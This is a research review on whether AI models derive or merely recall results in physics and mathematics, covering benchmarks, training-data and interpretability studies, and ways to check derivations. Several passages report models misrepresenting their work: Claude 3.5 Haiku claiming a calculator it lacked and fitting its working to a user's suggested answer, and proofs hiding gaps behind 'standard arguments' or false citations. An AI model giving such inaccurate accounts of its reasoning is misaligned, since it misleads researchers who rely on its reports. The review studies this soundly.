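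One of the main doubts about the results is that answers may have leaked to the companies that train the models. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule this out, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. Leakage cannot explain the answers that corrected the key, because a model that had memorised a leaked answer would have repeated the contributor's mistake, but leakage could still explain some of the other answers. The new checks began with disagreements between the model and the key, so they would have missed any error that a contributor and the model shared.

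Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. The one problem that no agent solved requires working backwards from a given curve to a differential equation that would produce it. The problem statement also uses some terms loosely.

### A formula for gluon amplitudes

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force. A scattering amplitude determines the probability that a collision turns one set of particles into another. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, which describes how its spin is aligned with its motion. A standard argument is that the tree-level amplitude, the simplest part of the full amplitude, is zero if exactly one gluon has negative helicity.

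*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual argument for setting these amplitudes to zero tacitly requires a choice of reference direction, which becomes impossible when the particles' momenta line up in a particular way. This alignment can occur in a spacetime with two time dimensions, which theorists use as a mathematical tool. A model that simply recalled the usual result would wrongly answer zero in this case.

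The amplitudes can be built up one gluon at a time, but the expressions grow quickly, and the one for six gluons already has 32 terms. They become much simpler when one gluon decays into all the others. For n gluons, the amplitude is then

A = [s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × [s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)] × … × [s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2+…+(n−1))] / 2ⁿ⁻².

Here s(i, j) is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a certain product of the momenta of gluons i and j. The expression 2+3 means the momenta of gluons 2 and 3 are added first. Each square bracket equals −2, 0 or 2, and there are n − 2 of them, so the amplitude is always −1, 0 or 1.

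GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. Guevara and colleagues, including an OpenAI representative, checked the solution by hand using the step-by-step construction. They also confirmed that it satisfies several known constraints, such as the rule for what happens when one gluon's energy approaches zero.

The formula extends a pattern that appears in the cases with three to six gluons. Finding it therefore resembles the student's guess at an integral in the first section. The paper does not include the prompts, so readers cannot tell from it how much guidance the models received.

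### The nine-loop calculation

In August 2026, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel published a challenge for AI on the blog 4 gravitons. It concerned the amplitude for six particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods. They calculate the amplitude as a series of corrections called loops, and each extra loop takes far more work. A group led by Lance Dixon had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. A month after the challenge, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) described how Anthropic's Claude had completed the ninth.

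*仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how Claude completed a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 a single prompt describing the problem, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. The model worked for several days with the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and uses physical laws to eliminate the unsuitable ones.

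Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, each costing about $1,000 to $2,000, and the two results matched on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Because the same model did both, a misreading of the problem could have affected both results, but Dixon's independent verification guards against that.

In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a follow-up post on the blog, von Hippel says that the problem had "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". Von Hippel was surprised that it took so little computing power, having expected it to require a new technique. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

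The calculation is therefore strong evidence that a model can get new results by carrying out a long published method, but weak evidence that it can invent a method. Anthropic paid von Hippel for the original post, and von Hippel did not see the model's logs, so the claim that the model needed almost no guidance rests on Anthropic's account. But the model was publicly available, so other physicists can test it on similar problems.

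### Proofs that mathematicians had not published

*First Proof* (2026) introduced a similar test for mathematics. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions for a week. The organisers did not grade the solutions or check how much human help went into them.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next test themselves, giving four AI systems 24 hours to prove ten new results without human help. Each result had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the organisers tried candidate problems on several models and dropped two that followed quickly from published results. Thirty experts reviewed the AI systems' proofs without knowing which system had written them.

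At least one system gave an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts the best system's score at six or seven. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

The clearest example of how the systems used earlier work is a problem by Richard Schwartz about Möbius bands, loops of paper with a half twist. Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new problem asks for a similar result about bands made of triangles that change shape in a specified way. Schwartz chose it so that the published theorem would not apply directly. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew the old proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

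Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof to the new setting. Two reused the argument down to its labels (T, B, D and H) without citing the paper. The systems could fetch some papers during the test, so they may have found the argument online or reproduced it from training data. Either way, they had to adapt it, and the referees accepted the mathematics.

The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, simply applied Schwartz's theorem. The theorem covers maps that preserve lengths, but the maps in the new problem do not, so the referees rejected the solution. Technical faults had also disrupted Momus's run.

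Recalling too little can also limit a solution, as in a problem about independent random events that each happen with probability p. Each event that happens scores points equal to its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total score is at least p with probability at least p. The condition fails for three equal weights and p = 0.35, because the score reaches 0.35 only if at least two events happen. The probability of that is 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³, or about 0.28.

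Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had noticed its connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture and used a published partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A system called ProofCouncil derived a useful condition that was essentially a case of the conjecture, but it did not recognise the conjecture or recall the literature on it, so it missed the result for small p. It did prove the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new.

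Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the AI proofs often gave routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest ones, calling them "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reference to the literature can thus hide a gap in a derivation, as it probably did in Claude Opus 4.6's answer about the central charge.

### The third batch

The organisers tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil calls several models many times to produce and check its proofs, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

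Both scores were two problems higher than in the previous batch, when the OpenAI model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and scoring rules had changed. For the same reason, the gain is only rough evidence of improvement.

In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), every solution from the one open-weight system contained major errors. The paper lists the system's base model as Kimi K3, which scored 94.7 per cent on QFT-Bench. The two tests cover different subjects, but the contrast suggests that a high score for final formulas does not guarantee that a model can write a sound proof.

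### Theorems that nobody had proved

An unsolved problem has no complete proof to recall or leak. Chandra and colleagues cite two famous examples from autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI published a proof, with a formal version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

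AI agents also settled a long-standing conjecture about percolation, with a proof in Lean. Percolation starts with an infinite grid and keeps each link with probability p, independently of the others. Above a critical value of p, the remaining links contain an infinite connected cluster. The agents proved that there is no such cluster exactly at the critical value, for grids of two or more dimensions.

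Most experts already believed the percolation conjecture, so a model could have recalled the expected answer, but not a proof for all dimensions, because none existed. A model's proof of such a conjecture therefore rules out the claim that AI can only repeat finished solutions, but it does not show how much of the argument was new.

A Lean proof leaves little doubt that the derivation is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) raises this point about the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of them, but when the paper was written, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

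### Why published successes overstate reliability

Companies announce the problems their models solve, but often nobody counts the failures. Readers who see only the successes learn what a model can do but not how often it succeeds.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release contained 372 results from about 4,000 open problems given to the model, a rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the results as full solutions, which would be about 6 per cent of the problems. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

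*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and counted failures as well as successes. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another, for a score of 3 per cent. The other four models settled none. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 per cent of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* with web search, but those physics problems had known solutions that adapted existing methods. Nobody knew how to settle the conjectures, or whether a model could do so within the limits.

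A low success rate does little harm if a checker rejects the wrong proofs. GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts on *FrontierMath Erdős* reached the spending limit without a verified solution, so they misled nobody. Without a checker, experts have to find the errors. The third batch of First Proof therefore deducted points for incorrect answers, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

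## Evidence from training data and from inside the models

To find out what a model draws on when it solves a problem, researchers have examined its training text and its internal activity as it works.

### Common numbers and rare ones

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often each number appeared in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published its 800-gigabyte training set. They counted how often each number occurred in that set, then asked the models to multiply about 100 numbers by every number from 1 to 50.

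The largest model, GPT-J-6B, saw two worked examples and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. It got 35.9 per cent of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition, it scored 88.2 per cent and the gap was 16.8 points.

Part of this gap probably arises because each tenth contains only about ten numbers, and the most common ones are likely to include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by any method. Size cannot explain the difference of more than 20 points between 23 and 24, but the model may have learned a better internal representation of 24, which would help with both calculation and recall. The gap between common and rare numbers almost vanished when the model converted decades to years, where the rule is to add a zero.

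*Finding Memo*, a later experiment with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, varied the names in mathematics questions. The model was also more accurate with names that had appeared more often in training, but the largest gain in accuracy, 4.8 per cent, came from training on varied names and testing on new ones.

### Completing half a question

Counting how often numbers appear in the training text requires access to that text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, avoided this requirement by giving a model the start of a benchmark problem and checking whether it could write the rest.

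Given the opening words of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. The number n must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1, but the opening words don't contain enough information to work out the answer. Llama3.1-8B continued the same words with a different problem.

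The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2 per cent on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its training data. The comparison with newer tests is essential, because the end of a question can be easy to guess. Even Llama completed 10 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80 per cent of the text. A score of zero is weaker evidence that the problems were absent from the training data, since a model could have seen them in translation or in different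 words.

A model that can complete a question has stored it, but might still work out the answer when it sees the whole question. Wu and colleagues investigated this using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on public tests even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues confirmed this on MATH-500, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

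The two sets of problems differ in other ways, though. The new ones are pure arithmetic, often with long decimal answers, and the rewards depended on how close an answer was to the correct one. The model also already scored far better on MATH-500 without the usual chat formatting, so much of its apparent gain there came from adapting to the prompt format.

Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3. Qwen3 models may therefore have recited some of the MATH-500 solutions they wrote while seeing only their most recent working.

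### Tracing an answer to training documents

The direct way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would be impossibly expensive. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model, using the formula

influence = −aᵀH⁻¹d.

- d is the gradient of the model's error on the document. Training on the document pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
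- H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any push that the other documents resist.
- a is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer.

A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. For a language model, H is too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

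Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation, and the models wrote out their steps.

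For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Ruis and colleagues found results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in less influential documents, so the answers to the reasoning questions were not simply missing from the sample.

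Documents that showed a method were more influential. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics that calculates a slope, such as a JavaScript function containing (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

These results are good evidence against the models retrieving stored answers, at least for simple problems, but not against their using templates, since the slope formula is itself a template. Ruis and colleagues found that the similarity between questions came mostly from the procedure and partly from the layout of the written steps.

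The researchers scored only a sample of the training text, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and they accept that models can retrieve answers that appear often enough in training. It is therefore still unclear whether models retrieve famous physics formulas or derive them. The study also leaves out fine-tuning, so it cannot show what a reasoning model learns when it is trained to write extended working.

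### Many narrow rules for one subtraction

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and contains thousands of units called neurons. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these components affect the model's answer. They run the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, save its internal activity, and insert a piece of that activity while the model works on another, such as 226 − 68. If the answer changes, that piece contributed to the calculation.

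Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this method on four models, mainly Llama3-8B. The models had to answer immediately, with a single token. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each layer of the second half of the network were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple rules. One neuron activated for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. For 226 − 68, the small effects of many neurons added up to make 158 the most likely answer, without any single neuron computing it.

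Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. It did not fall further because several rules support each answer. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums.

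### Adding 36 and 59 by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account of the same kind of calculation, based on how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. In all three models, the internal representation of a number closely follows a shape that combines a straight line with several circles. Position along the line represents the number's size. Each circle works like a clock face that starts again after 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and adding two numbers means adding their rotations.

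For 36 + 59, the clocks work as follows.

| Clock restarts after | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Combined turn | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 (one full turn) | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 (after a full turn) | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight line gives the approximate size of the sum, which rules out 195. In GPT-J, the calculation has four stages:

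1. The model represents 36 and 59 on the line and the circles.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both representations to the last position in the text.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the representation of 95.
4. Later layers convert this into a high probability for the token "95".

To check that the model uses these shapes, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its actual activity with the fitted version, which preserved most of the effect on the answer. They could not find out how the third stage combines the rotations, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The method is imperfect, since GPT-J solved only 80.5 per cent of the sums.

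The two accounts may describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that takes input from the ten-number clock would be active for every sum ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would class that as a heuristic. They regard the circles as only part of the mechanism.

### How Claude added and how it explained the sum

A 2025 Anthropic study, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and mapped how the features affect one another. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "ends in 5", like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

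When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The map for its answer showed no such steps. The model had learned to calculate and to explain calculations separately, so its explanation was not evidence of how it found the answer.

Claude used the table entry for 6 and 9 in other contexts as well as in direct addition questions. For example, the entry helped it predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, by adding 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In another example, Claude calculated (4 + 5) × 3 by using 9 as an intermediate result. Claude can therefore combine stored rules without writing anything down.

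The study on the Transformer Circuits Thread also compared Claude's written working with the map. To find √0.64, Claude wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the map showed that it did. To find cos(23423), it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have, and the map showed no sign of a real calculation. In a third case, the problem involved multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude changed its working to reach them.

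This shows that a model can fit its working to a known result, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done with the central charge. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases where their method gave a clear picture. They also caution that the method can miss parts of a calculation.

### Stored rules within a written derivation

A model that uses heuristics for small calculations can still derive a long result. Suppose it expands (x + 36)(x + 59) by writing

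x² + 59x + 36x + 2124 = x² + 95x + 2124.

The 95 may come from the rough estimate and the memorised table entry that Claude used, but the expansion is still a derivation, because the rule for multiplying out brackets justifies the left-hand side and the rule for collecting like terms justifies the right. Under the theorems on written steps, each forward pass can likewise do little computation, as long as the text carries its result to the next pass.

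The heuristics affect reliability because a rule that covers most but not all pairs of numbers will cause occasional errors, which add up over a long calculation. The heuristics reveal much less about how the model chose to expand the brackets. To find out whether it recalled that plan, researchers would have to trace its choices over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Anthropic's maps cover one token at a time and do not explain why the attention heads select particular earlier text.

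Very little of this evidence concerns algebra. Ruis and colleagues tested linear equations only on the larger model and only with positive solutions, because that model could not reliably solve others. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested equations of the form x − a = 0, where their circles and line explained the model's behaviour slightly less well than a general statistical summary did. The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. Results on one-token sums are weak evidence of how a current reasoning model integrates a function or derives a scattering amplitude.

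### Looking inside models for fragile answers

More recent work looks for the internal causes of failures on altered problems. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in school word problems or the way numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of the 677 problems. Like the capability-loss rates for renamed Putnam problems, these figures do not count any problems that went from wrong to right.

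Han and colleagues then took 60 failures from each model and inserted activity from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The same kind of failure can have different internal causes, so a repair that works on one model may fail on another. Even for Llama, the best repair they tried fixed only 12.2 per cent of failures. They focused on the final answer, so they could have missed errors that began earlier in the written working.

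*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) similarly looks for the parts of a model responsible when an irrelevant clause leads to a wrong answer.

A competition announced in July 2026 extends the question to olympiad mathematics and much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives entrants a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as new variable names or added typing errors. Their program has to predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change, and it may use the model's weights, internal activity and token probabilities. The organisers planned 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and wrote the solutions as short programs so that they could generate new versions of the problems.

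In two of the organisers' examples, GPT-5.2 fell from 100 to 60 per cent on a reworded problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60 to 30 per cent on one with typing errors. They picked these examples to show that the changes can lower accuracy, so the examples do not indicate how often frontier models fail. If each percentage came from ten attempts, the second drop could easily be due to chance.

Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of the question was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. One that used signs of the model's confidence while it wrote its working reached 69 per cent. The margins of error, about 8 and 10 points, are too wide to establish a difference between the two, though one would make sense if much of the reasoning happens in the text.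 Even an accurate predictor would only identify fragile answers, which are not necessarily recalled. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

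## How to test a model before relying on its derivations

A research group cannot yet determine which of a model's derivations to trust by looking inside the model. The group has to test the model on the kind of problem it wants to solve, and the final expression is the easiest thing to check first.

### Comparing the final expression with a known answer

A computer algebra system can subtract the expected answer from the model's answer and try to simplify the difference to zero. If it succeeds, the two answers are equal, provided its assumptions about the variables hold. If something is left over, they may still be equal. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can settle every such question for expressions that combine one variable, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 through addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Algorithms exist for narrower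 classes, such as polynomials, where multiplying out the brackets and collecting like terms is enough. A grader should therefore record a leftover as undecided rather than wrong.

Putting random numbers into both expressions settles many of these cases. A single clear disagreement proves that they differ. Agreement is only evidence, but for polynomials the Schwartz–Zippel lemma measures how strong it is. Suppose the difference is a polynomial of degree d that is not identically zero, and each variable takes a random value from a set of N numbers. Then

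probability that the difference comes out as zero ≤ d/N.

A nonzero polynomial of degree 20 in one variable has at most 20 roots, so if the value is drawn at random from a set of a million numbers, the chance of hitting a root is at most 2 in 100,000. The same bound holds for any number of variables, and two independent trials reduce it to 4 in 10 billion. The arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding can hide a small difference.

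The lemma does not cover sines and exponentials. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so testing only whole numbers would never distinguish it from zero.

Test values also have to come from the range that the problem allows. The derived formula for a ball thrown from a platform and the shot-put formula agree for upward throws, but if the thrower aims 45° downwards, with the same speed and height as before, the derived formula gives 3.66 m and the shot-put formula gives −13.66 m. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, a benchmark of engineering calculations, report a case in which two formulas differ only outside the allowed range. A model gave a digital signal as cos(πn/8), while the answer key had cos(15πn/8). The two have opposite signs at n = ½ but are equal at every whole number n, and a digital signal is defined only at whole numbers. The benchmark's automatic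 check compared the numbers in the two formulas and gave only partial credit, although both experts who read the answer called it correct.

The benchmark checks answers to some of its symbolic problems by putting sample values into both expressions. On 30 expert readings not used to design this rule, the check accepted no wrong answers but rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. A person should therefore review the answers that such a check rejects.

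### Units and limiting cases

A new research result has no known answer to compare against, but a group can still check its units and its behaviour in special cases. These checks are quick and catch many errors, but not all. If a model wrote 3gh instead of 2gh under the square root in the platform formula, the units would still be right, and setting h to zero would still give the familiar range on level ground. Checking a horizontal throw would reveal the error, because the range should then be v√(2h/g). It helps to choose several special cases, so that each term in the formula affects the result in at least one of them.

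None of these checks tests how the model reached its result. Claude Opus 4.6's formula for the central charge would pass all of them, even though the calculation the model showed gives a different answer.

### Checking the numbers along the way

Models can score far lower when their working is graded than when only their final answers are. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' full proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent and every other model scored below 5 per cent, although such models already did well in competitions that mark only the final answer. The best systems have since improved greatly. ProofCouncil, for example, scored nine out of ten in the third batch of First Proof.

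Expert grading is slow, so Gull and colleagues automated part of it. Their 150 problem templates are short programs that choose realistic values, write the question and calculate every intermediate quantity. Another program then searches the model's working for those quantities and recalculates any arithmetic the model displays. In the updated benchmark, which tests eleven models, this program flagged at least one displayed calculation that did not follow from its own numbers in up to 23.2 per cent of a model's correct answers. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on.

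This program cannot detect a wrong rule followed by the right numbers. The hydraulic radius of a channel, for example, is its cross-sectional area A divided by its wetted perimeter P. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution and changed one line to

R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m.

The area is 6.48 m² and the perimeter is 7.5 m, and the calculation still uses A/P. Every intermediate value and the final answer are correct, and only the stated rule is wrong. The researchers planted 60 errors of this kind and 60 altered digits, then asked language models to judge the altered steps.

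| Checker | Wrong rules caught | Altered digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 0 of 60 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

The judges missed most of the wrong rules even though they had a reference solution. None of them marked an unaltered step as wrong. A wrong rule with correct numbers may be a writing error, but it is also what you would expect from a model that already has the result and adds a rule afterwards. Checking the units of every stated rule would catch the error in this example, because P/A has units of 1/m.

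Checking for specific intermediate values can also penalise a valid shortcut. One problem asks for the vorticity of a flow, which measures its local rotation, and the reference solution calculates two derivatives at a point before combining them. A model combined the formulas first, got 3x, and substituted x = 1.3 to get the correct answer, 3.9. It scored one out of three for intermediate values, so a low score on this measure is a reason to read the working but doesn't prove that the model made an error.

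### Language models as judges

A language model can grade more derivations than a research group has time to read, but it grades poorly without a reference proof. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STORM-BORN*, collected difficult derivations from recent research papers and found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave flawed attempts a perfect score. When they used the same model to grade a separate set of derivations, they gave it a reference proof for each and found this crucial for reliable scoring, though they do not report how much it helped. Their rubric awarded up to two points each for correctness, completeness and similarity to the reference. A group that wants to know whether a model can derive results should drop the points for similarity, because a valid derivation that takes a new route would lose them.

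Giving a judge the correct answer has a drawback. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 130 were correct throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the working. Eight language models judged the solutions both with and without being given the correct answer.

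When the judges knew the correct answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Knowing it did not help them find errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. On average, they caught about 52 per cent of those errors when they didn't have the answer and 44 per cent when they did, a difference that could be due to chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges false answers. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the flagging rate dropped by 66 points, to well below the rate with no answer provided. When they presented a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the working. The judges were largely checking whether the answers matched and, when they didn't, finding fault with the working to justify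 the verdict.

A judge should therefore grade the steps before receiving the answer. A reference proof usually ends with the answer, so it may introduce the same bias. Removing the last lines of the reference might help, but neither study tested this.

Even a good judge misses some errors. When Claude Fable 5 was not given the answer, it flagged 73 per cent of solutions that contained an error and 4 per cent of those that did not. If 10 derivations in 100 contained an error, a judge with those rates would flag about 11, of which about 7 would contain an error and 4 would not. It would miss about 3 faulty derivations.

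Among the 24 solutions with correct answers and faulty working, only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In one, the model had to count how many of a set of numbers lie below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them must be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was correct because both are below 14. Most of the other errors were in side remarks, in attempts that the model later abandoned or corrected, or in calculations that did not affect the result.

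A useful rubric records whether each step is valid, false or merely unsupported, and whether the answer depends on that step. The "unsupported" label would catch gaps like those in some of the First Proof solutions. Graders also need practice using the rubric. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of physicists agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent of the time on which step was the first to go wrong.

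### Translating a derivation into Lean

Before Lean can check a derivation, someone has to translate it into Lean's language, and groups increasingly use language models for this. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether such translations preserve the original meaning. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean statements, and a proving program tried to prove or refute each statement. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

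In one example, the solution assumes that 3ˣ = 5 and correctly reaches the value 45, which the researchers changed to 51. Kimina, a model trained to translate into Lean, declared x as a real number in the correct version but as a whole number in the false one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any statement can be proved from an impossible premise, so Lean will accept a proof that the value is 51.

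All four specialist translators often corrected false steps in this way. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also corrected false ones most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

A group can test its own derivations the same way by translating a deliberately false version of each important step and confirming that Lean cannot prove it. It can also use Lean to try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone, which would expose the mistake about whole numbers. A translation could pass both tests and still differ in meaning from the original, so a person has to read the final theorem and its definitions.

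### Choosing problems and checking the answer key

The test problems should come from the group's own field and be new, so that the model cannot have seen the answers. Some should come in pairs, an original and a variant with renamed symbols, as in PutnamGAP, or extra parameters, as in ASyMOB. Changing only the wording is a weak test of recall. When Gull and colleagues reworded 275 problems, no model's accuracy changed significantly, but the numbers and structure stayed the same, so a memorised method would still have worked.

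Answer keys often contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective, so a perfect solver could lose marks on up to 16 of them. Other questions had more than one reasonable answer. One question on metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

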